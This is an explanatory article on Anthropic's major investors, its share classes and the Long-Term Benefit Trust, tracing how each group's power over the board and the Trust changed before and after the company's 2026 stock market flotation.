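# Anthropic's major investors and the limits on their governance power

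## Who are Anthropic's major investors, and how did they get their stakes?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Seven people founded it in 2021, including the siblings Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. Anthropic has raised large sums to pay for the computing power needed to build and run its models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total before its stock market flotation at $141 billion. The flotation in November 2026 raised about $117 billion more after fees, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

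### Shares, votes and boards

A share usually gives its holder a vote and a financial claim on the company's profits and on whatever remains if the company closes or someone buys it. A company can separate these rights by issuing several classes of stock and setting the rights of each in its charter, the certificate of incorporation it files with the state (Delaware, in Anthropic's case). Anthropic has issued some stock that carries a financial claim without a vote, and some that carries only a vote.

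A company's stockholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the biggest decisions. A charter can give each class of stock its own board seats, so an investor can own a large part of a company without electing any directors. At Anthropic, a majority of the directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

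Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

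Private companies raise money in rounds, labeled by letter. Investors in a round normally buy preferred stock, which has financial priority over common stock. At Anthropic, only some series of preferred stock carried votes. Amazon invested mostly through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares. Whenever a company issues new shares, existing shareholders who don't buy any own a smaller percentage of the company, which investors call dilution.

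### The first backers and FTX

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and has funded research on the risks of AI, led Anthropic's Series A in 2021. The round raised $124 million, far less than later rounds.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested about $500 million. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* dates the investment to 2021, though Anthropic didn't announce the round, a $580 million Series B, until April 2022. Anthropic was valued at $3.4 billion at the time, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). At that price, $500 million would buy about 15% of the company if the valuation included the new money, or about 13% if it didn't.

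When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the Anthropic shares belonged to Alameda Research Ventures, a part of Bankman-Fried's group that filed for bankruptcy with the exchange and was later renamed Clifton Bay Investments. The administrators had to sell the group's assets to repay customers and creditors, and the Anthropic stake was among the best of those assets. Dilution had cut the stake to roughly 8% by 2024, but Anthropic had grown so much that it was worth far more than the original holding.

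In February 2024, FTX's administrators asked the bankruptcy court for permission to sell its Anthropic stake in portions, at times that suited Anthropic's own fundraising. Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* based its $1.4 billion figure on a valuation of about $18 billion, while a press report that same month valued the company at closer to $15 billion. Judge John Dorsey approved the request that month, and two sales followed.

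The first sale covered two-thirds of FTX's stake. Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), which the seller filed with the court, is dated March 22, 2024. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*, citing the court papers, reported that 24 buyers took 29.5 million shares for $884 million, or about $30 a share. ATIC Third International Investment, of Abu Dhabi, bought 16.6 million of them for $500 million, and the trading firm Jane Street bought 3.3 million for $100 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reported that funds managed by Fidelity bought nearly 1.5 million for over $44 million. It also tied ATIC to Mubadala, an investment company linked to the Abu Dhabi government.

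In a May 31, 2024 filing, the administrators disclosed that they had agreed to sell the remaining shares, about 15 million, in a second sale for $452.2 million, again at $30 each. The venture fund G Squared bought 4.5 million for $135 million, and more than 20 other funds bought the rest. BeInCrypto reported that some creditors objected, arguing that the shares should benefit FTX's customers.

The two sales totaled about 44.5 million shares and $1.34 billion. Some sources report lower totals. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) gives $884 million as the price of the whole position, but that was the price of only the first two-thirds. BeInCrypto and Bitcoinist both report that FTX received around $800 million from the two sales, but the first sale alone brought in more. Their figure is close to the profit, which is $1.34 billion minus the $500 million Bankman-Fried had invested.

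The buyers of Bankman-Fried's shares almost certainly got no say in Anthropic. Dario Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that Anthropic had given Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. Someone who buys existing shares ordinarily takes over the seller's rights, so if Amodei's account is right, the buyers got no votes. The shares were also divided among many buyers. ATIC, by far the largest, ended up with about 3% of the company, G Squared got less than 1%, and dozens of funds split the rest of the shares sold, so the buyers would not have formed a bloc even if every share had carried a vote.

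### The venture firms

While FTX's stake was tied up in bankruptcy, venture capital firms took over leading Anthropic's funding rounds. Spark Capital led the $450 million Series C in May 2023, and its partner Yasmin Razavi came to hold the one board seat that voting preferred stockholders filled. Menlo Ventures led the next round, of $750 million, at a valuation of about $18 billion, the same figure FTX's administrators were using. Anthropic had raised about $11 billion by the end of 2024, according to Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), and most of it came from Amazon.

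Funding rounds then grew quickly. Lightspeed Venture Partners led a $3.5 billion round in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Six months later, Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion Series F at a valuation of $183 billion, led by the investment firm Iconiq with Fidelity and Lightspeed as co-leaders. BlackRock, Blackstone, the Singaporean state fund GIC and the Ontario teachers' pension plan also took part.

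Iconiq first invested at that $183 billion valuation, which looked late. It has invested more than $6 billion in total, its largest deal ever. *造富盛宴临近兑现* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese financial report, valued the holding at about $17 billion shortly before the flotation. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) valued it at more than $26 billion by the time trading began.

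More than 400 venture investors hold Anthropic stock, but no venture firm owns more than 5% of the company, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Menlo and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of stock at the flotation price, and Bessemer Venture Partners held about $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). In most technology flotations, the firms that led the early rounds own a tenth or more of the company. Anthropic's rounds became too large for any single fund to keep up with, and the companies that could keep up were its own suppliers.

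### Amazon, Google and the other suppliers

Amazon promised in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Over the next two years it lent the company $8 billion through convertible notes, some of which it later converted into non-voting preferred stock. In the second quarter of 2026 it bought another $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock in two rounds of $5 billion each, according to 董's article *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. This brought its total investment to about $18 billion. Amazon has also committed to invest up to $20 billion more if certain conditions are met, though its 2026 purchases may already have used part of that amount.

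The notes turned out to be worth far more than the stock. They convert at a price fixed when Amazon made the loans, either about $2.09 or about $5.05 a share depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). By the IPO, each dollar lent at the lower price could be converted into roughly $40 of stock.

Google also began investing in 2023. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported that court documents later showed Google owning about 14% of Anthropic, with a contractual cap of 15%. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion paid immediately and the rest subject to conditions. By the eve of the IPO, it had paid in about $23 billion. Outsiders found the size of its stake hard to track. In October 2026, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook estimated it at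 5.6%, reasoning that the large funding rounds must have diluted it, but the prospectus soon showed a stake more than twice that size.

Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia joined in late 2025 with commitments of up to $5 billion and $10 billion.

Anthropic raised two more private rounds before its IPO. The Series G in February 2026 raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The Series H in May raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, led by the investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia. According to Smalera, the memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part in the Series H, and $15 billion of the round was money that large cloud companies had already committed. Adding up the headline totals of successive deals therefore counts some of the money twice.

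### The flotation

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 18, 2026, at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had indicated to investors. Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The company initially offered 980 million Class A shares, its ordinary voting stock (Anthropic, 2026). The banks managing the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion, and existing shareholders who sold some of their stock received the rest.

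Alongside the public offering, Anthropic (2026) sold 313 million Class N shares to seven companies for $26 billion, at the same $83. Class N has the same claim on profits as Class A but no vote except where the law requires one. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, worked through the final prospectus and set out what each company paid:

- Google and Nvidia, $10 billion each
- the chipmaker AMD, $2.5 billion
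- Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, $1 billion each
- TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, $500 million

All seven supply Anthropic or the industry that equips it. Anthropic could already expect nearly half of the $26 billion. Zinner points out that Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion counted against financing they had promised earlier, so the sale turned conditional promises into cash and reduced what Anthropic could call on later by the same amount. Nvidia's purchase also matches the $10 billion it had committed in 2025, a connection Cape Fear Advisors presents as its own inference.

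Amazon bought nothing in the private sale, but its holding grew when the flotation converted some of its notes into shares. The notes had a face value of $6.2 billion and could convert into 1.84 billion Class N shares. Their terms stop conversion once Amazon holds 12% of the company, and Amazon chose not to waive that cap, so it received only about 293 million shares at the flotation. The rest of the notes, convertible into 1.55 billion shares, remain as debt. They can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Otherwise, Anthropic must repay them in cash when they fall due.

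After the flotation, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4%, according to the final prospectus. Amazon can probably own 14.6% under a 12% cap because the two percentages use different share counts. 董 describes the cap as applying to a partly diluted total, which includes some shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. If all the notes converted, Amazon would own 23.6%.

These stakes differ slightly from other published figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) used a preliminary filing based on an assumed price of $74 and a smaller offering. The final percentages leave out the 147 million extra shares the banks bought. With those shares included, Amazon has about 14.5% and Google about 13.3%.

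| Investor | When | Amount | Type of security | Latest known stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 2021 | Led $124 million Series A | Preferred stock | — |
| FTX | 2021–22 | About $500 million | Non-voting shares, by Amodei's account | None; sold in 2024 for about $1.34 billion |
| Spark Capital | From 2023 | Led $450 million Series C | Preferred stock | Under 5% |
| Menlo Ventures | From 2023–24 | Led $750 million round | Preferred stock | About $25 billion at $83 a share |
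| Lightspeed | From 2025 | Led $3.5 billion round; co-led Series F | Preferred stock | About $25 billion at $83 a share |
| Iconiq | From 2025 | Over $6 billion | Preferred stock | Over $26 billion |
| Amazon | 2023–26 | About $18 billion | Convertible notes and non-voting preferred stock; now Class N and remaining notes | 14.6% |
| Google | 2023–26 | About $33 billion | Mainly convertible notes; now Class N | 13.4% |
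| Nvidia | Committed 2025, bought 2026 | $10 billion in the private sale | Class N | At least 0.9% |
| Microsoft | Committed 2025, bought 2026 | $1 billion in the private sale | Class N | At least 0.09% |

The share count used also affects the smaller holders' percentages. Anthropic had about 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the flotation, before the banks' extra purchase, which values it at $1.10 trillion at $83 a share. Including every share it may still have to issue to employees, Amazon and others raises the count to about 18.1 billion and the value to $1.51 trillion. Press reports use both figures. A $25 billion holding such as Menlo's is a little over 2% of the shares outstanding, but under 2% if the potential shares are included.

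Amazon and Google are by far Anthropic's largest outside investors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, values their shares at about $161 billion and $147 billion at the IPO price, for which they paid roughly $51 billion. Amazon has 1.94 billion shares and Google 1.77 billion, so each owns more of Anthropic than its seven co-founders combined. The co-founders kept between 237 million and 241 million shares each, or nearly 1.7 billion in total.

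## What say did investors have while Anthropic was private?

While Anthropic was private, some of its investors could vote, but the largest could not. Voting investors filled one board seat, and changing the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent required some of their votes. The rules changed several times between 2021 and October 2026. Outsiders pieced them together from court filings, remarks by company officials, and charters ordered from the state of Delaware.

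### Preferred stock with and without votes

The charter separated preferred stock that carried votes on general matters from Non-Voting Preferred Stock. Some Series C shares carried votes and others did not, so the funding round alone did not always show which kind an investor held. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time in May 2024 that no Series B shares carried votes, which supports Amodei's later account of Bankman-Fried's shares.

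Israel also told Time that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares and so could not elect directors. Regulators and court filings later confirmed this. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined both companies' dealings with Anthropic. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon's first $4 billion went into notes that could convert only into non-voting stock. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google's notes had the same limit, and that its existing shares carried no votes and no right to a board seat.

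The court filings that revealed the size of Google's stake in March 2025 confirmed this. They also showed that Google had no right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, according to a New York Times report that Gruber (2026) quotes. Amazon's position had not changed by April 2026, when a company filing valued its stake at $42.2 billion in convertible notes and $32 billion in non-voting preferred stock, Fortune (2026) reported.

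### The investors' seat

When its Series C closed in May 2023, Anthropic created a board seat for investors in that round and later ones to fill. In September, it explained that it wanted investors' perspectives "directly represented" on the board. Razavi, of Spark Capital, took the seat.

At first the seat carried one vote, like the others. Between the charters of September 2023 and March 2025, Anthropic added a clause that gave the seat more power. For matters listed in a separate contract, the Investors' Rights Agreement, the board could need the approval of either the investors' director or at least 61% of the directors then serving. The Trust was due to elect three of the five directors, or 60%, so its directors could not have decided a listed matter by themselves. They would have needed Razavi or one other director. Razavi did not have a veto, because the other four directors could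 outvote her.

How much this mattered depends on what was on the list, which Anthropic had not published. If the list included dismissing the chief executive, the clause took away a board majority's most important power. But it may have covered only the financial matters that investors usually protect, such as new debt or the sale of the company.

By September 2026 the charter no longer contained the clause. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found only one special power left for the investors' director. If Anthropic issued certain kinds of new stock, such as stock for a new employee option plan, without that director's approval, anti-dilution protections for existing investors would take effect. loops thought the Investors' Rights Agreement probably still gave the director other powers.

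### How the Trust gained its majority

The Trust dates back almost to the company's founding. Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into its Series A documents in 2021, with a first director due in 2023, and in the meantime asked lawyers to find weaknesses in the design. The company also changed its stated purpose, from AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in the 2021 charter to humanity's long-term benefit in later versions (Willison, 2026).

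Anthropic finalized the design with its Series C in May 2023, when it created the Class T stock and issued it to the Trust. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and the trustees have chosen their successors since. Investors had no part in these choices. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), by the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that trustees serve one-year terms and must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments.

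Class T let the Trust elect a growing number of the five directors:

- one from 2023
- two from July 2024
- three, a majority, from November 2024

The Trust would get its third seat, and with it a majority of the board, on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Fundraising brought that date forward by two and a half years, to November 2024. Amazon had paid in $2.75 billion eight months earlier, in March 2024, which may have brought the total past $6 billion.

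The Trust was slow to use these rights. Anthropic had planned for the Trust to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but did not announce one until May 2024. That director, Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent, replaced the departing Luke Muehlhauser, so the board stayed at four people. The Trust elected its second director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in May 2025, when it had been entitled to three for half a year. Its defenders replied that the charter set no deadline and that finding the right person takes time.

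The charter gave three of the five board seats to the Trust, one to voting preferred stock and one to common stock. Dario and Daniela Amodei both sat on the board, and one of them would have had to leave once the Trust filled its third seat. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven, which gave common stock a second seat and the Trust a fourth. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, joined in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April. The Trust then had four of the seven directors, about seventeen months after it first had the right to a majority.

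The majority was short-lived. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. The board then looked like this, according to loops:

| Who elects | Seats | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Voting preferred stockholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| The Trust, through Class T | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

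After Kreps left, three of the six directors were the Trust's. The charter gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, an extra vote to break ties, except where he had a conflict of interest. He would therefore have decided if the Trust's directors had voted one way and the other three the opposite way. The Trust could have secured a majority at any time by filling its vacant seat.

The Trust also had vacancies. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, left in December 2023. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in April 2024 for a government post, and the Trust had not replaced either man by the end of May. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson had also left by the time the Trust announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge. In August 2026, Cuéllar left the Trust, which oversees Anthropic's board, to become the company's chief global affairs officer,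 a management position that the board oversees.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed four trustees in late October: Stubbs, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, security analyst Richard Fontaine and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity. Only Shah remained from the original five, and one seat was empty.

### Could stockholders overrule the Trust?

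Anthropic said from the start that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the Trust's consent. It called this a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, and said the required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained power. It did not say how large a supermajority was required.

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024), who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that nothing Anthropic had made public showed the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to overrule it. They might never need to, since trustees who expected to lose their powers would avoid provoking them. Stein-Perlman also took Anthropic's secrecy about the percentage of shares required as evidence that the Trust was weak, because publishing the figure would do Anthropic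 little harm unless it was embarrassing.

Within days, Time published an interview in which Israel answered the point about Amazon and Google. In June, Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from Delaware and published its thresholds in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could approve a change in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust's last phase-in step.

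| Route | Votes needed | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By group (all three must agree) | Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| | Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| | Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| All together | All stock with a general vote, except Class T | 75% | 85% |

A change to the Trust's section of the charter also needed 75% of the board. On a full board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the Trust's three. But between Kreps's arrival and Hastings's, the board had four members, and the Trust had elected only Kreps. If the charter counted only serving directors, the other three could have met the 75% requirement without Kreps.

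Amazon and Google could not help change the Trust by either route, or block a change by abstaining. Their shares were non-voting preferred stock, which the charter excluded from both the votes in favor and the total used to calculate the percentages. Their convertible notes also had no votes, and would have converted into more non-voting stock.

The exclusion made the threshold easier for other shareholders to reach. If a quarter of a company's stock has no vote, 85% of the votes comes to about 64% of the stock. But the first route required 75% of the founders' votes, and on the second, holders of more than 15% of the votes could block a change. After the flotation, the seven co-founders held about 18% of Anthropic's outstanding stock, excluding Amazon's and Google's shares. Their share of the votes beforehand was probably higher, because the public did not yet own shares and other investors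 also held non-voting stock. From November 2025, investors therefore probably could not have overruled the Trust by either route if the founders were united against doing so.

Investors could veto the first route. A veto took either the holders of more than half the Series A, the round Tallinn had led, or the holders of just over a quarter of the other voting preferred stock. This made it hard for the founders to weaken the Trust on their own.

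Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 on a paper arguing that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust, a power the magazine called a "kill switch". That description leaves out the founders, whose votes mattered most under the charter's thresholds.

Stein-Perlman's concerns eased over time. When he first read the charter, most of his questions remained, but he called the absence of anything bad a small positive update. He had also worried about a provision that let the company and long-standing stockholders "enforce" the Trust. He later heard from someone outside Anthropic that this was ordinary Delaware law and applied only if trustees broke the rules. He could not work out who held the voting shares, but he tentatively came to think the thresholds were "super reasonable".

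His remaining concern was that the Trust Agreement, which he still could not see, might give stockholders an easier way around the Trust than the charter did. Morley and his co-authors had written that the agreement and the charter shared "a single, harmonized set of processes" for changes. That makes an easier way less likely, though they were describing their own client's arrangement.

Ozzie Gooen, commenting on Stein-Perlman's post, thought that few boards work well and that outsiders should assume a governance structure is mediocre until they see good evidence otherwise. Another commenter doubted that Amazon and Google would have invested billions if the Trust could halt the company's work for months or years. Others answered that investors might think a halt unlikely, or accept some chance of losing everything in exchange for a large expected return. That answer seems right, because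 the investments reflect what Amazon and Google expected the Trust to do, which is weak evidence of what it was able to do.

A third group of critics accepted that the Trust had legal power but doubted that it would use it. They pointed to part-time trustees, slow appointments and the loss of the two trustees who knew most about AI safety. Israel had given them some support. He told Time that directors elected by the Trust owe stockholders the same duties as other directors, so they probably could not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board did in November 2023, when it fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. (Altman returned five days later, after pressure from staff and investors.) A defender of the Trust objected that these directors still have different incentives, because they usually own far less stock than a founder. The vacancies are harder to explain, because the Trust left seats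 empty that would have given it a majority, even though nobody had outvoted it.

### The charter of September 2026

Anthropic amended its charter again in September 2026 as it prepared to go public. In the new version, loops found no way for stockholders to override the Trust. The charter allowed the Class T stock to become ordinary common stock, but only if the Trust consented and a supermajority of several classes approved. loops inferred that any way to dismantle the Trust must be in the Trust Agreement.

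The change from the older charter may be smaller than it looks. Stein-Perlman noticed in 2024 that the older version also let only the Trust decide to convert its stock, and that it seemed to bar Anthropic from taking away the Trust's powers while that stock existed. That seemed to conflict with the rules for amending the charter, and he set it aside as a probable misreading. Neither he nor loops wrote as a corporate lawyer. Anthropic may have removed an override in 2026, or the override may never have been as clear as the percentages made it seem.

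loops raised one more uncertainty. The charter mentioned a Voting Agreement that the Trust appeared to have joined, and Anthropic had not published that either. Such agreements can commit stockholders to vote for particular candidates, so this one could in principle have limited the Trust's choice of directors.

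## What can each class of shareholder decide now?

The September charter lasted until the IPO. In September, Anthropic also asked its shareholders to approve a special share giving the seven co-founders collective control of most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The share now exists, so enough voting stockholders presumably approved it, giving up most of what their votes could decide.

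### The five classes of stock

Anthropic set out five classes of common stock in its registration statement of October 26, 2026. The public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Holder | Economic rights | Votes | How it converts or ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | Full | One per share, together at most 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | Does not convert |
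| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote | Ends once fewer than three co-founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only | Holder loses it on joining a competitor |
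| T | The Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes most directors; no general vote | No end date |

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Their 50.1% does not depend on how much stock they own. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic can issue new Class A shares without diluting the founders' 50.1%.

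The founders can also give away most of their stock. Each has pledged to donate 80%, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that a co-founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote. After the pledged donations, the seven founders would own about 2.5% of Anthropic's outstanding stock. If they each gave away 98%, they would own about 0.25%, and Founder LLC would still win any general vote requiring only a simple majority.

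Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds about 5% of the company, or 846.8 million shares. All of them are Class N, so the fund's managers have no general voting rights.

### Who chooses the directors?

The Trust elects and removes four of the seven directors through its Class T shares. Shareholders elect the other three in the general vote, but Founder LLC can decide all three elections with its Class F shares alone. Public shareholders therefore cannot elect any directors as long as the founders agree.

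Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan hold three of the Trust's four board seats. The fourth, formerly Jay Kreps's, was still vacant in early October. Hastings is the lead independent director, and Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from late October. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the other three board seats, and Daniela chairs the board.

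Investors no longer have a seat of their own, because the general vote now fills every board seat except the Trust's four. Spark and the other early backers can no longer by themselves elect Yasmin Razavi, who held the investors' former seat. To stay on the board, she will need the founders' support at each election.

Zinner, working from the final prospectus, notes that one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board has an additional approval requirement, but does not name the approver. If the founders or their directors must approve that director, the Trust can freely choose only three of the seven. They could leave the board split three to three by withholding approval, and Dario Amodei broke ties under the September charter.

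### The trustees

Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the Trust. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Ben Bernanke won a Nobel Prize in economics for his research on banks and financial crises, as Anthropic (2026) noted when announcing his appointment. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

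None of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety research, although Anthropic's registration statement lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the company intends them to have. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

The trustees choose new members by majority vote and can renew trustees' one-year terms without limit. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, on which co-founder Daniela Amodei sits. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies because the Trust controls most of the board. The committee can't veto an appointment, and investors get no advance notice.

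Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the structure "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The founders helped select the first trustees, and he thought this could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

According to Popular AI, the registration statement expressly denies the Trust's trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Some press reports describe a stronger power to block important decisions. The difference may be explained by a provision in the September charter, found by loops, that required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops presumed that the Trust could then try to stop the action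 through its directors.

### Three examples of the general vote

The Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so a fund that buys 10% of them gets 4.99%. Even a fund that owned every Class A share would lose to Founder LLC, 49.9% to 50.1%.

In practice the gap is wider, because the co-founders also own nearly 1.7 billion Class A shares. Anthropic probably has around 9 billion Class A shares, judging by its 13.2 billion shares outstanding and the known Class N holdings. On that estimate, the founders' Class A shares add about 9% of the general vote, bringing their total to nearly 60%. Dario Amodei also casts the votes of two charities that own Anthropic stock, under proxies the charities cannot revoke, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

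Amazon's 1.94 billion shares carry no general votes while Amazon holds them. If it sold them all to unaffiliated buyers, the shares would become Class A, and the buyers would have roughly 9% of the general vote. The founders would lose no voting power from Class F, since the new votes would come out of the same 49.9%. The fund in the first example would drop from 4.99% of the general vote to about 4.1%, even if it sold no shares.

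The third example is a deadlock. Founder LLC normally votes as a majority of its remaining members decides. If they cannot form a majority, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose 60% of Class A votes favor a proposal. Class F then adds 30.06% of the general vote to the 29.94% from Class A, for a total of 60%. The fund's shares would in effect carry 10% of the general vote instead of 4.99%.

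Deadlocks should be rare. If all seven founders vote on a yes-or-no question, one side must have at least four votes. A deadlock can happen only if someone abstains, the vote is among several options, or the number of members is even, as it will be when the first founder leaves.

### What happens when founders leave?

The Class F share lasts until Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 consecutive days. If the majority rule still applies when only three members remain, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

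Class A would then have the whole general vote, and the fund's 4.99% would become 10%. Public shareholders could choose three directors, but probably not all at once. KSL reported that the board would split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Many companies once used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, since a buyer had to win elections in more than one year to replace most of the board. At Anthropic, an investor who won every available election would still have only three directors to the Trust's four.

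Amazon and Google would still have no general votes, because Class N shares do not convert when Class F ends. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point. He seems right about control of the board, though the Trust's directors would have to deal with public shareholders who have much more power to embarrass them.

### Who can change or overrule the Trust?

The Trust Agreement was secret for more than three years. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to its registration statement. The Trust has no end date. It can be changed, but Stokel-Walker reports that this would take substantial agreement among several parties.

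Class F shareholders cannot remove the Trust's directors on their own, because the general vote does not cover those directors. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them. His summary does not give the votes or steps this would require.

Employees' voting power comes from Class E shares. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described Class E as a planned source of tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes the final version as a vote on "specified protections". This suggests that some changes need the consent of both the founders and the employees, which fits Mowshowitz's reading.

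Delaware law also normally requires the board to approve a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it, and the Trust elects most of a full board. To strip Class T of its powers through the charter, founders and employees would therefore need the support of at least one of the Trust's directors, or a vacancy in the Trust's seats. The Trust Agreement is a separate contract, and changing it need not follow the same procedure. If it allows founders and employees to replace the trustees or dissolve the Trust, they could take away the Trust's control without amending the charter. Mowshowitz's reading is most plausible for a change of that kind.

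Employees might also be a weaker check on the founders than their separate vote suggests. At OpenAI, staff pressure helped Sam Altman return as chief executive in 2023, and most of the directors who had fired him soon left. Anthropic's employees work for its founders, and those who leave for a competitor lose their Class E stock. In a dispute between the founders and the trustees, many would probably side with the founders because they know them.

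Outside investors hold no Class F or Class E shares. They can propose changes, but Founder LLC can defeat any proposal that goes to the general vote. If founders and employees are enough to overrule the Trust, outside investors cannot block them. Before the flotation, holders of voting preferred stock could veto one of the two routes for changing the Trust. The agreements Stokel-Walker mentions may still include a Class A vote. A high enough threshold in that vote would give large public shareholders a veto, but not Amazon or Google.

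Class N has some protection because Delaware law normally lets a class vote separately on a charter amendment that would make its rights worse, even if its shares otherwise have no votes. Amazon and Google own most of Class N, so together they could probably block a change that cut its claim on profits, but this gives them no say over the Trust.

The original Trust Agreement had a clause that let long-standing stockholders enforce it if they held enough equity, regardless of their votes. If the agreement still contains this clause, Amazon and Google might qualify even though they hold Class N stock. They could then object if trustees broke the rules, but not because they disliked a director.

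Anthropic also planned for the possibility that Class T would pass to someone with no commitment to its mission. The new holder could choose different directors, but KSL reports that those directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

### Should public shareholders have more say?

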